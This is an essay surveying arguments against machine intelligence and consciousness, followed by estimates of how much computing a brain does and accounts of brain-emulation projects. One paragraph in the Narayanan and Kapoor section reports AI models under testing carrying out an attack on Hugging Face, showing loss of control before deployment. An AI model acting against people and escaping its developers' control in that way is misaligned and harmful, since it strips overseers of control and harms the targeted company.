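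Searle also observed that a simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet. A contributor to *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, a discussion on LessWrong, replies that a simulated calculator does add. Searle's point therefore depends on whether understanding is more like a storm or like addition, and the Chinese room argument doesn't establish which.

Even if Searle is right, a hospital could still use his Chinese room as an interpreter. His argument is about understanding, so it is compatible with a machine that equals the brain in everything it does.

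### Seth on consciousness and life

Searle called his own position biological naturalism. He thought that brains cause consciousness through their particular biology, much as stomachs digest food. The neuroscientist Anil Seth has revived the idea. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025), he challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. The main steps of his case are these:

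1. People expect intelligent machines to be conscious because intelligence and consciousness go together in humans, and because anything that talks seems to have a mind. These are biases rather than evidence.
2. The same software can run on many different computers, but in a brain it is hard to separate what the cells do from what they are made of. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* gives the example of neurons that interact with metabolism.
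3. Brains evolved to keep bodies alive, and feelings such as hunger and fear seem closely tied to that job.
4. So consciousness is "more likely a property of life than of computation".

A computer could also simulate metabolism, though including it would make simulating a brain much harder. Seth argues that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) accepts this difference but notes that it doesn't show that biology is necessary, because a simulated process may still do the same job. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things.

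In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines two systems that learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well. He says one could be conscious and the other not, but anyone who claims this needs an argument. That seems fair, although a language model's conversation is poor evidence that it is conscious.

Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes Seth's defence of a biological view but thinks Seth is probably wrong to rely on predictive processing. This is the theory that a brain works by constantly predicting its inputs and correcting its mistakes. Computers can do that too, so the theory is an odd basis for claiming that they can't be conscious.

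Seth treats intelligence and consciousness as separate questions, so he could accept a machine that outperformed people at everything. His argument is a bigger problem for successionists like Faggella, who want humanity's successor to be conscious. If Seth is right, nobody can create a conscious successor by writing better programs for ordinary computers.

### Penrose's use of Gödel

The physicist Roger Penrose, unlike Searle and Seth, did claim that people can do something no computer can. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Any consistent set of formal rules that covers basic arithmetic leaves some true statement about numbers unproved. Penrose argued, in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and a later book, that:

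1. Suppose a mathematician's insight is really the working of some algorithm, F.
2. If F never proves anything false, there is a true statement, G, that F cannot prove.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So she can do something F cannot, and her insight is not F after all.

Since this works for any F, he concluded that mathematical insight is not an algorithm. He suspected it depended on undiscovered physics, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff proposed that quantum effects in tiny tubes inside neurons were responsible.

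The problem is the claim that the mathematician can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To know that G is true, she would have to know that F, an algorithm as complicated as her own brain, never contradicts itself. She has no way of knowing this, and mathematicians do contradict themselves. Turing had already said in 1947 that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent.

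Penrose and Hameroff's theory also faces objections from physics. Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that the quantum states it requires would break down in a warm brain within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, far too soon to affect thought. Hameroff and others disputed the figure, but few neuroscientists have adopted the theory.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith need no new physics. They are materialists who accept that the brain produces the mind, but they think that nobody will ever be able to model it well enough. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), dated 9 October, they defend the argument of a book they first published in 2022:

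1. Computers run algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models.
2. A person in a natural and social environment is a complex system. It keeps evolving, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no stable set of possible states.
3. Mathematics can describe such systems only partly and for limited purposes.
4. A machine that learns from past data therefore cannot be relied on when such a system does something new.
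5. Intelligence is the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, so no machine will have general intelligence.

They express this in terms of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Their example of a process that isn't ergodic is a gamble borrowed from Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of those numbers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a huge crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But the wealth of someone who wins half the time is multiplied by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5% a round. If everybody starts with $100, the typical gambler has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while a few enormous winners raise the expected average to about $13,000.

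Developers train a model to make few errors on known examples and hope it will make few errors in use. This works if new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that in human life they never do, so good results in training do not guarantee good results in use.

Landgrebe and Smith are right that success is not guaranteed, but it is still possible. A good driver usually copes with next year's roads, though nobody can guarantee it. The gamble is also an awkward example for their argument, because a computer can model it perfectly in a few lines of code. They reply that real complex systems are not so simple, but then the obstacle is complexity, and a lack of ergodicity alone is not enough to stop a computer from modelling a system.

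Another difficulty is that they say the brain responds well to non-ergodic events without preparation. If one physical system can do this after a limited history, they need to explain why no machine could. They argue that we have no adequate mathematical model of how the brain does it. But evolution produced the brain without such a model, and AI developers don't start with one either.

Believers often answer critics like these with an argument from physics:

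1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. It changes according to physical laws.
3. A universal computer can simulate any finite physical system as accurately as one likes.
4. So a computer could, in principle, do whatever a brain does.

The claim about universal computers is the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985 with a quantum computer in mind. Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture. They add that nobody could measure what a simulation would need, which is the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles and everything in the brain's surroundings that affects them. Even an exact simulation, they say, would reproduce only one course of events and could not predict an open environment.

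The point about measurement is a good reason not to expect anyone to copy a particular brain particle by particle. But a machine can equal the brain's performance without being a copy, and it doesn't have to predict an open environment, since people can't do that either. If a simulated person reacted to events as sensibly as the original, she would be just as intelligent. Believers sometimes overstate the argument from physics, which shows at most that a suitable program could exist, and somebody would still have to find it.

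Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that fresh tests, which developers cannot prepare for, will show that machines can't cope with sequences of words absent from their training. This already looks doubtful, because almost any long conversation includes sentences nobody has written before. In July 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Landgrebe and Smith themselves cite SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks partly based on private code. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out in 2025, but newer models have done much better. Landgrebe and Smith concede that faults in existing tests would not prove their thesis.

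### The intractability proof

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that thinking is computation and that a program for behaving like a person exists, points that other critics deny. But they argue that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect perfect examples of situations and of what people do in them. She may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

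Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, A(s) is what the program does in it, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of human-like ones for that situation. A behaviour picked at random is human-like with probability |B_s|/|B|. The length of the situation's description is n, and ε(n) is a margin that may shrink as n grows, but not too quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like. Random choice would succeed 1% of the time, and a program that succeeded 2% of the time would pass. Dr. Ingenia does not have to find such a program every time, but her chance of finding one must not be negligible.

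The proof that even this is too hard relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies strings of 0s and 1s, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The puzzle is to say which. It follows from a 2022 proof by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara that this is intractable, meaning that (on standard assumptions) no method solves it without the work growing astronomically for longer strings. But suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for her own task. She could then solve the puzzle:

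1. She gives her method the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
2. She tests the resulting program on fresh strings, and repeats the whole process several times.
3. If the best program clearly beats chance, she answers that a perfect program exists. Otherwise she answers that none does.

This would quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so her fast method cannot exist. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" at best, and that artificial general intelligence is not inevitable.

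*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in this reasoning. The proof rules out a method that works for every set of examples a computer could quickly generate, but Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work for human behaviour, which is highly structured. A chess player's moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. If the proof used the labels on a standard collection of photographs instead of human behaviour, it would show that computers cannot learn to recognise photographs, although they have done this well since 2012. It would even show that computers cannot learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

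Hard problems often have easy cases. *A Critique of Yudkowsky's Protein Folding Heuristic* gives the example of predicting the shape a protein folds into. The general problem is intractable, but DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many natural proteins because evolution has kept only a small and fairly regular selection of the possible proteins.

Someone might defend the proof by saying that people can carry out almost any procedure, including encryption, and that nobody can learn to predict a well-encrypted message without the key. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that examples showing their working might be much easier to learn from. A machine would fail if the examples left out the working and the key, but failing to guess someone's secret key has little to do with intelligence.

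Guerzhoy thinks a repaired proof would need to define "human-like" exactly and account for inductive biases, which are a learning method's built-in preferences for some patterns over others. The right preferences can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. He claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour unlearnable, and does not claim to have shown that it is learnable. The journal that published the proof accepted his reply for 2026.

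Guerzhoy also argues from evolution. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures that talk. If producing them was an intractable problem, then either something astronomically unlikely happened here or computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. Evolution took billions of years across a whole planet, so the argument doesn't show that a company can do the same in a decade.

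The theorem is also hard to reconcile with experience. If it applied to human behaviour, today's AI would barely beat random choice in complicated situations. Van Rooij and colleagues accept that AI seems more human than this, but attribute this to undemanding tests. Many tests are undemanding, but a chatbot that chose its words almost at random could not write a coherent email.

### LeCun and world models

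Yann LeCun expects machines to reach human-level intelligence, but not through language models. He thinks these models lack a good world model, an internal picture of how things behave that lets an animal predict the results of its actions. Guerzhoy classes this as a doubt about learning, because a large enough network could represent a world model but might not be able to learn one from text.

LeCun's case begins with how children learn. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through her eyes. A large language model of early 2024 was trained on about 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text, one fiftieth as much, although no person could read that text in a thousand lifetimes. People rarely write down what every child knows about cups and stairs, so he thinks models will not learn it from text alone. But much of what a child sees is repetitive,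 and blind children still grow up intelligent.

LeCun has proposed an alternative since 2022. A program hides part of a video from a network, and the network predicts an abstract summary of the missing part. Predicting every pixel would waste computation on details like the movement of leaves. A planner can then use the predictions to choose between actions. In 2025, LeCun's team at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on over a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could direct robot arms to pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is promising but still far from human-level intelligence. LeCun has since left Meta and started a company, AMI Labs, to develop the approach.

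Experiments on what language models learn have produced evidence for both sides. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of the board, and when the researchers altered this record, its moves changed to match. Two years later, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on taxi routes in New York. It gave almost perfect directions, but the map implied by its answers had impossible streets, and when the researchers closed 1% of the real streets, its accuracy fell to about 67%. Networks can therefore learn a world model from sequences of symbols, but they can also perform a task well without an accurate one.

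LeCun's most specific prediction failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when you push the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Language models could answer such questions within about a year.

He has also argued that language models are doomed because they write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays on course is

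(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model never recovers from one. But reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back. They now produce useful answers after writing many thousands of tokens, so the forecast that long answers would be hopeless has also failed.

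LeCun's claim about efficiency has held up better. He often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more data. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that something else would replace the current kind of language model at the centre of AI systems in three to five years. That prediction cannot be judged until 2028 at the earliest.

### Marcus on reliability

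Gary Marcus also thinks that human-level AI is possible but that language models are the wrong route. He mainly objects that neural networks do well on cases similar to their training examples and fail unpredictably on others. In the 1990s he trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave them odd numbers, they still put 0 at the end. A person would have seen that the rule was to copy. Marcus concludes that AI needs explicit symbols and rules as well as networks, a combination known as neurosymbolic AI.

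He saw the same weakness in a June 2025 study by researchers at Apple, which Landgrebe and Smith also cite. The researchers gave reasoning models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs between pegs. The models did well with a few discs but failed completely with more, even when they were given the method. Critics replied that a stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, which was too many for the models to write out. The same models could easily write a program that solved the puzzle. The critics' defence seems good for the tallest stacks, but some failures came well before the models ran out of space to write the moves.

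Language models now routinely write and run programs to do calculations. Marcus counts this as a victory for neurosymbolic AI, while believers see a network using a tool, much as a person uses a calculator. If such systems succeed, both sides can claim credit, so the question of who was right about networks will remain unsettled.

Many of the errors Marcus publicised have disappeared. In 2020 he mocked GPT-2 for saying that clothes left at the dry cleaner's were at "my mom's house", a mistake later models don't make. His best-known headline, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He was writing largely about reliability and reasoning, but anyone who took the headline as a forecast of stagnation would have been badly wrong. In December 2022 he predicted that people would be unable to connect GPT-4's output reliably to other software. Companies soon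 built products that did so, and Astra can now operate a computer's programs by itself, though it still makes mistakes.

Marcus also correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and would not be AGI. Newer models still state falsehoods confidently, though less often. Naam's figures on everyday work at Google and OpenAI also support Marcus's complaint. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on whether AI will be able to do a list of difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

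### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on AI's effects than on its capabilities. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform the economy, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control throughout.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting people to change how they work. Laboratories can invent quickly, but the other two steps are slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories gained little when they first replaced a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, once owners had redesigned their buildings around many small motors. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but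 for only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours.

They also reject the idea of a ladder of intelligence with humans on one rung and superintelligence far above. In their view, the important measure is power, meaning the ability to change the world, which people have always increased with tools. They think chance or missing information limits performance on many tasks, so a cleverer machine would gain little. For example, they predict that AI will not do much better than trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting events such as elections or persuading people to act against their own interests.

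The forecasting prediction still held in October 2025, when the best human forecasters remained ahead of the best models on a test called ForecastBench, though the models were catching up. The persuasion prediction is more doubtful. In a 2025 experiment by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, a language model was better than paid human persuaders at convincing people to give wrong quiz answers, which cost those people money. The persuaders were not trained experts, so the prediction has not strictly failed, but it looks much less likely to hold than it did before.

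The attack on Hugging Face by AI models also casts doubt on Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence about control. They expected companies to have good commercial reasons to keep unreliable AI away from anything important, but these models were still being tested, and nobody had decided to trust them with anything. The attack supports the case for strict limits on what AI can access, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, but it shows that companies can lose control of a model before they deploy it.

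Narayanan and Kapoor's central forecast, that the economy will change over decades, will take years to test. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic is compatible with it, because they never denied that laboratories could move quickly. AI that companies could use without first reorganising would count against the forecast. Factories had to be redesigned to make full use of electric motors, but an AI that learned a job as a new employee does could fit into a company as it was, and perhaps reorganise it afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that employers would still need to trust the AI, regulators would need to approve it, and somebody would be liable for its mistakes.

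## How much computing a brain does, and attempts to simulate one

Some of these critics deny that a computer could do what a brain does. Those who think it could still have to work out how powerful the computer would need to be. Researchers usually measure this in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. Brains don't do arithmetic this way, so researchers estimate how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do the same work. Their estimates range from about 10¹² to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

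Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed these figures for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to the foundation, had suggested some of the arguments. Carlsmith asked how much computing would be enough, given the right software. He compared this to planning a bridge by studying the only similar bridge in the area, which might show that 100,000 bricks are enough but not whether a better design would need far fewer.

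### Scaling up from the retina

Scientists understand the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, better than most of the nervous system. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compared it with robot vision programs that did a similar job:

1. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image.
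2. The retina processes about ten such images a second.
3. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so it needs 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions a second to match the retina.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

Moravec's earlier estimates were lower. In the 1970s he compared switching in the brain with switching in computer circuits and got 10¹². In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by the number of neurons and got 10¹³. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) explains that he then scaled by volume instead, which raised the estimate tenfold, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

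More seriously, 100 instructions may not capture everything the retina does with a patch of image. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict how retinal cells respond to natural scenes, and even the less demanding ones use roughly 10⁷ FLOP/s per cell. At that rate, a million cells would need 10¹³ FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure for the retina. Much of that computation could probably be shared between cells, and Carlsmith gives these results little weight, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of program.

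Moravec's hardware forecast was fairly accurate. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, he predicted that cheap machines would have enough power to match the brain in the 2020s. In 2025 Nvidia launched a gaming graphics card that costs about $2,000 and does about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

### Counting synapses

The most common method counts the signals that pass between neurons. A neuron adds up the electrical effects of the signals it receives and, if its voltage passes a threshold, fires a brief pulse called a spike. The spike travels to junctions with other neurons, called synapses, where it raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. If each of these events takes a certain amount of arithmetic to simulate, then

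FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per second at each × FLOP per spike

In 1999 Ray Kurzweil assumed the brain has 100 trillion connections, each doing 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. In 2005 he gave 10¹⁹ as an upper bound for simulating a particular person's personality, because he allowed a thousand calculations per spike for complicated interactions inside the neuron.

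Carlsmith thinks many estimates of this kind assume far too much firing. Spikes use a lot of energy, and the neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would take more than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith therefore uses a rate of between 0.1 and 1:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
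| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The low estimate counts a spike's effect as one addition to the next neuron's voltage. The high estimate allows for the effect rising and fading over time, which another researcher estimated at 40 FLOP, and for things nobody has discovered yet.

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. A simple model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which describe the electric currents through a neuron's membrane, would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks these equations include more detail than a computer would need to match what people can do. He expects other kinds of signalling to add little to the total, because many chemical messengers act slowly and on whole groups of cells, and the brain's non-neuronal cells use only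 a small share of its energy.

He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match a human brain, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. He warns that the experts he consulted were not a representative sample and may have leaned towards low figures. His estimates assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data fast enough, which in practice is often the harder problem.

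### Choosing a level of detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe a more ambitious goal, which is to scan a particular brain and build software that models it closely enough to behave in essentially the same way. They call the software an emulation if it reproduces all the brain's relevant inner workings, and a simulation if it reproduces only some of them. They think engineers could emulate a brain without understanding how it produces thought, as long as they knew its parts and the rules by which each part affects its neighbours.

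The amount of computing depends on how small the parts have to be:

| What the model represents | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- |
| Groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons that fire spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Electrical activity in each section of each neuron | 10²² |
| The chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| Proteins as well | 10²⁶ |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

In an informal poll at their 2007 workshop in Oxford, most participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between individual neurons and metabolism. The computing estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million. Carlsmith also notes that the estimate for individual neurons doesn't match the method used elsewhere in the table. By that method, a quadrillion connections, at 10 FLOP each and a thousand steps a second, would take 10¹⁹ FLOP per second.

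Sandberg and Bostrom were not very worried by such errors, because they expected chips to keep improving so fast that a tenfold mistake would change the date by only about five years. They thought emulations of the human brain should be possible before the middle of this century if simulating the brain's electrical activity captures enough detail.

Finding out which details matter may take longer than building the computers. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard methods from neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, the kind of chip that ran early home computers. They could observe and alter every part of it, which nobody can do with a brain. The methods found interesting patterns but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

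### What one neuron can do

Most of the low estimates assume that a neuron adds up its inputs and then either fires or doesn't. But neurons receive most of their inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, which can process signals themselves. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites produced spikes five to ten times as often as the cell bodies did. In 2020 Albert Gidon and colleagues found that some dendrites in human brain tissue respond strongly to moderate input and weakly to strong input, a pattern that a single unit in most artificial networks can't produce.

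Carlsmith gives an example of why computation in dendrites might not matter much. If a neuron has 1,000 inputs, and adding each one takes 1 FLOP and computing whether the neuron fires takes 10, the total is 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are instead divided among ten sections of dendrite, each section takes 100 FLOP to add its inputs and 10 to compute its own output. The cell body then takes 20 FLOP to combine the ten results and compute whether the neuron fires. The total is 1,120 FLOP, about 11% more.

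However, the example assumes that the computer updates every input at every step. Carlsmith's main estimate is lower because it counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. If the dendrites needed updating every millisecond whether or not a spike arrived, modeling 100 sections per neuron could multiply the computing required by about a hundred.

The best-known evidence for a much higher figure comes from a 2020 experiment by David Beniaguev and colleagues. They took a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and trained artificial networks to predict when it would fire. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith calculates would use about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For 100 billion neurons, that comes to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the model, one hidden layer was enough.

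This is good evidence that a neuron's behaviour can be hard to predict, but weaker evidence that the neuron does an equal amount of useful computing. Predicting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, for example, even though the hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. Beniaguev and colleagues also expect that a smaller network might be enough. They proposed a better test: training a living neuron to do something that normally takes such a network, such as recognising handwritten digits. If it could, most of the estimates above would be much too low.

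### Twenty watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, roughly the power of a dim light bulb. That allows an estimate of the most it could possibly compute. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much energy as heat:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At body temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. Simon Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that neurons and synapses use between 10⁵ and 10⁸ times the minimum energy. Dividing the limit by those numbers gives about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ bits a second, which is close to Carlsmith's range, although a bit is not the same as a FLOP.

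Carlsmith finds it unlikely that a computer would need more FLOP/s than such limits suggest, but he doesn't think the argument is conclusive. The limits apply to the brain itself, and a computer might need a lot of arithmetic to imitate something a cell does in one step.

If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match a brain, about one Nvidia H100 would do. Many AI companies have used this chip since 2022, and it draws up to 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. If 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed, it would take a million of these chips and the output of a large power station.

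### A lifetime of thinking and a training run

These figures also allow a comparison between a person's upbringing and the training of an AI model. A billion seconds is about 32 years. A brain that did the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for that long would do

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP

OpenAI and Musk's xAI have not published how much computing they used to train GPT-4 and Grok 4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. On these numbers, GPT-4 took 20 times as much arithmetic as 32 years of human life, and Grok 4 took 500 times as much. The comparison changes completely with other estimates of the brain:

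| Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP in 32 years | GPT-4's training | Grok 4's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | one fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | one 50,000th as much | one 2,000th as much |

If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second or fewer, too little computing probably doesn't explain why today's models lack some human abilities. They must be missing something else, such as a better learning method, better data or a body.

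But passing the 10²⁴ figure doesn't make a model equal to a 32-year-old. GPT-4 passed it in 2023 and still failed at many things that most adults find easy. The figure also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a baby is born with, whereas a network starts with random weights.

The difference in energy is even larger. A brain uses about 5,600 kilowatt-hours in 32 years, around half of what an average American home uses in a year. Epoch AI estimated that training Grok 4 used about 310 million kilowatt-hours.

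### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, turned comparisons like this into a forecast of when AI might transform the world. She called her reference points biological anchors. Her method worked roughly as follows:

1. Start from Carlsmith's central estimate and assume that a transformative AI would need about ten times as much, 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because engineers may be less efficient than evolution.
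2. Estimate how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used several anchors and gave each a weight.
3. Predict how fast better algorithms will reduce that amount, how fast chips will become cheaper and how much more companies will spend.
4. Find when somebody could afford the training.

The lowest anchor was the 10²⁴ FLOP of a human upbringing, which she weighted at only 5%. The highest was the computing done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution, which she estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP/s for about a billion years, or roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. She gave most of the weight to figures in between, based on how neural networks need more data as they grow and on guesses about how long an AI would have to work on a task before finding out whether it had done well. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about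 2050. In 2022 she moved that date to about 2040.

Yudkowsky attacked the method in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that brains and computers use resources so differently that the brain's consumption is almost no guide to how much a machine will need. He pointed out that the brain also runs on 20 watts, and nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when engineers learn to supply a computer with 20 watts. He thought the requirement depends on the algorithm, and that a new idea could reduce it enormously at any time. He also noted that Moravec had used similar reasoning decades earlier and had expected human-level machines too soon.

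Karnofsky replied for Open Philanthropy that the anchors were better for setting limits than for choosing a year. Evolution produced human intelligence by blind trial and error. If developers could run as much trial and error as evolution did, they would probably succeed even without new ideas, and new ideas would only let them succeed sooner.

Karnofsky answers much of the objection, because Yudkowsky's point about new ideas is a reason to expect AI earlier than the limit implies. But the limit isn't firm, because the 10⁴¹ FLOP doesn't include the computing needed to simulate the planet on which evolution took place. We also know that evolution succeeded only because we are its result, and most planets with animals might never produce human-level intelligence.

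Since Cotra wrote, training runs have passed the estimated 10²⁴ FLOP that a brain performs while a person grows up. Anyone who agrees with Greg Brockman that AGI has arrived can take this as support for the anchor she trusted least. Everyone else has to conclude that this much computation is not enough with present methods, or that the estimate for the brain was too low.

### The Human Brain Project

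Some scientists have tried to build a brain in software. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that a human brain could be built within ten years, and that if he succeeded he would send a hologram to talk to the audience. He was already running the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was simulating a small piece of rat brain in detail.

The European Union chose Henry Markram's Human Brain Project in 2013 for a ten-year programme with a planned budget of about €1 billion. Many neuroscientists thought this was premature, since nobody knew which details of the brain a simulation had to include. In 2014 hundreds of them signed an open letter that criticised the project's narrow aims and its management, and threatened to boycott it. Markram lost control of the project the following year, and its new leaders concentrated on shared databases and tools.

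The project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, computers with brain-inspired chips, and personalised brain models to help surgeons plan operations for epilepsy, but it had not simulated a human brain. The largest result in the style of Markram's original plan was Blue Brain's 2015 model of about 31,000 rat neurons in a piece of tissue smaller than a grain of rice.

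A lack of computing power does not explain this. Markram said in 2012 that a very detailed simulation would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and the American supercomputer Frontier reached that speed in 2022. By 2018, however, he estimated that simulating the brain's molecules would take 4 × 10²⁹, 400 billion times as much. Because the project largely gave up the attempt, its outcome is weak evidence that emulation is impossible. It is better evidence that a bigger computer helps little when researchers don't know what the simulation should contain.

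### From wiring map to working brain

A connectome, a map of a nervous system's neurons and their connections, supplies part of what was missing. To make one, researchers preserve the tissue, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes.

John White and colleagues published the first nearly complete connectome in 1986, for the worm *C. elegans*, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections between them. Forty years later, nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. Stephen Larson, who works on an open project to build one, told Carlsmith that no model captured even half of what the worm's nervous system does.

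A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not what each one does with the signals it receives. It usually doesn't show how strong each connection is, how the neurons' responses change with experience, or which chemicals drift between them. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues stimulated a living worm's neurons one at a time and watched how others responded. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons influenced each other through chemicals, without a direct connection.

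Even so, the maps have improved quickly. In October 2024 a group called FlyWire published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Others mapped the fly's brain and nerve cord together in 2025. In April of that year the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses, along with recordings of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. Having both is a much better starting point for a simulation than a map alone, but the sample is only about one five-hundredth of a mouse's brain.

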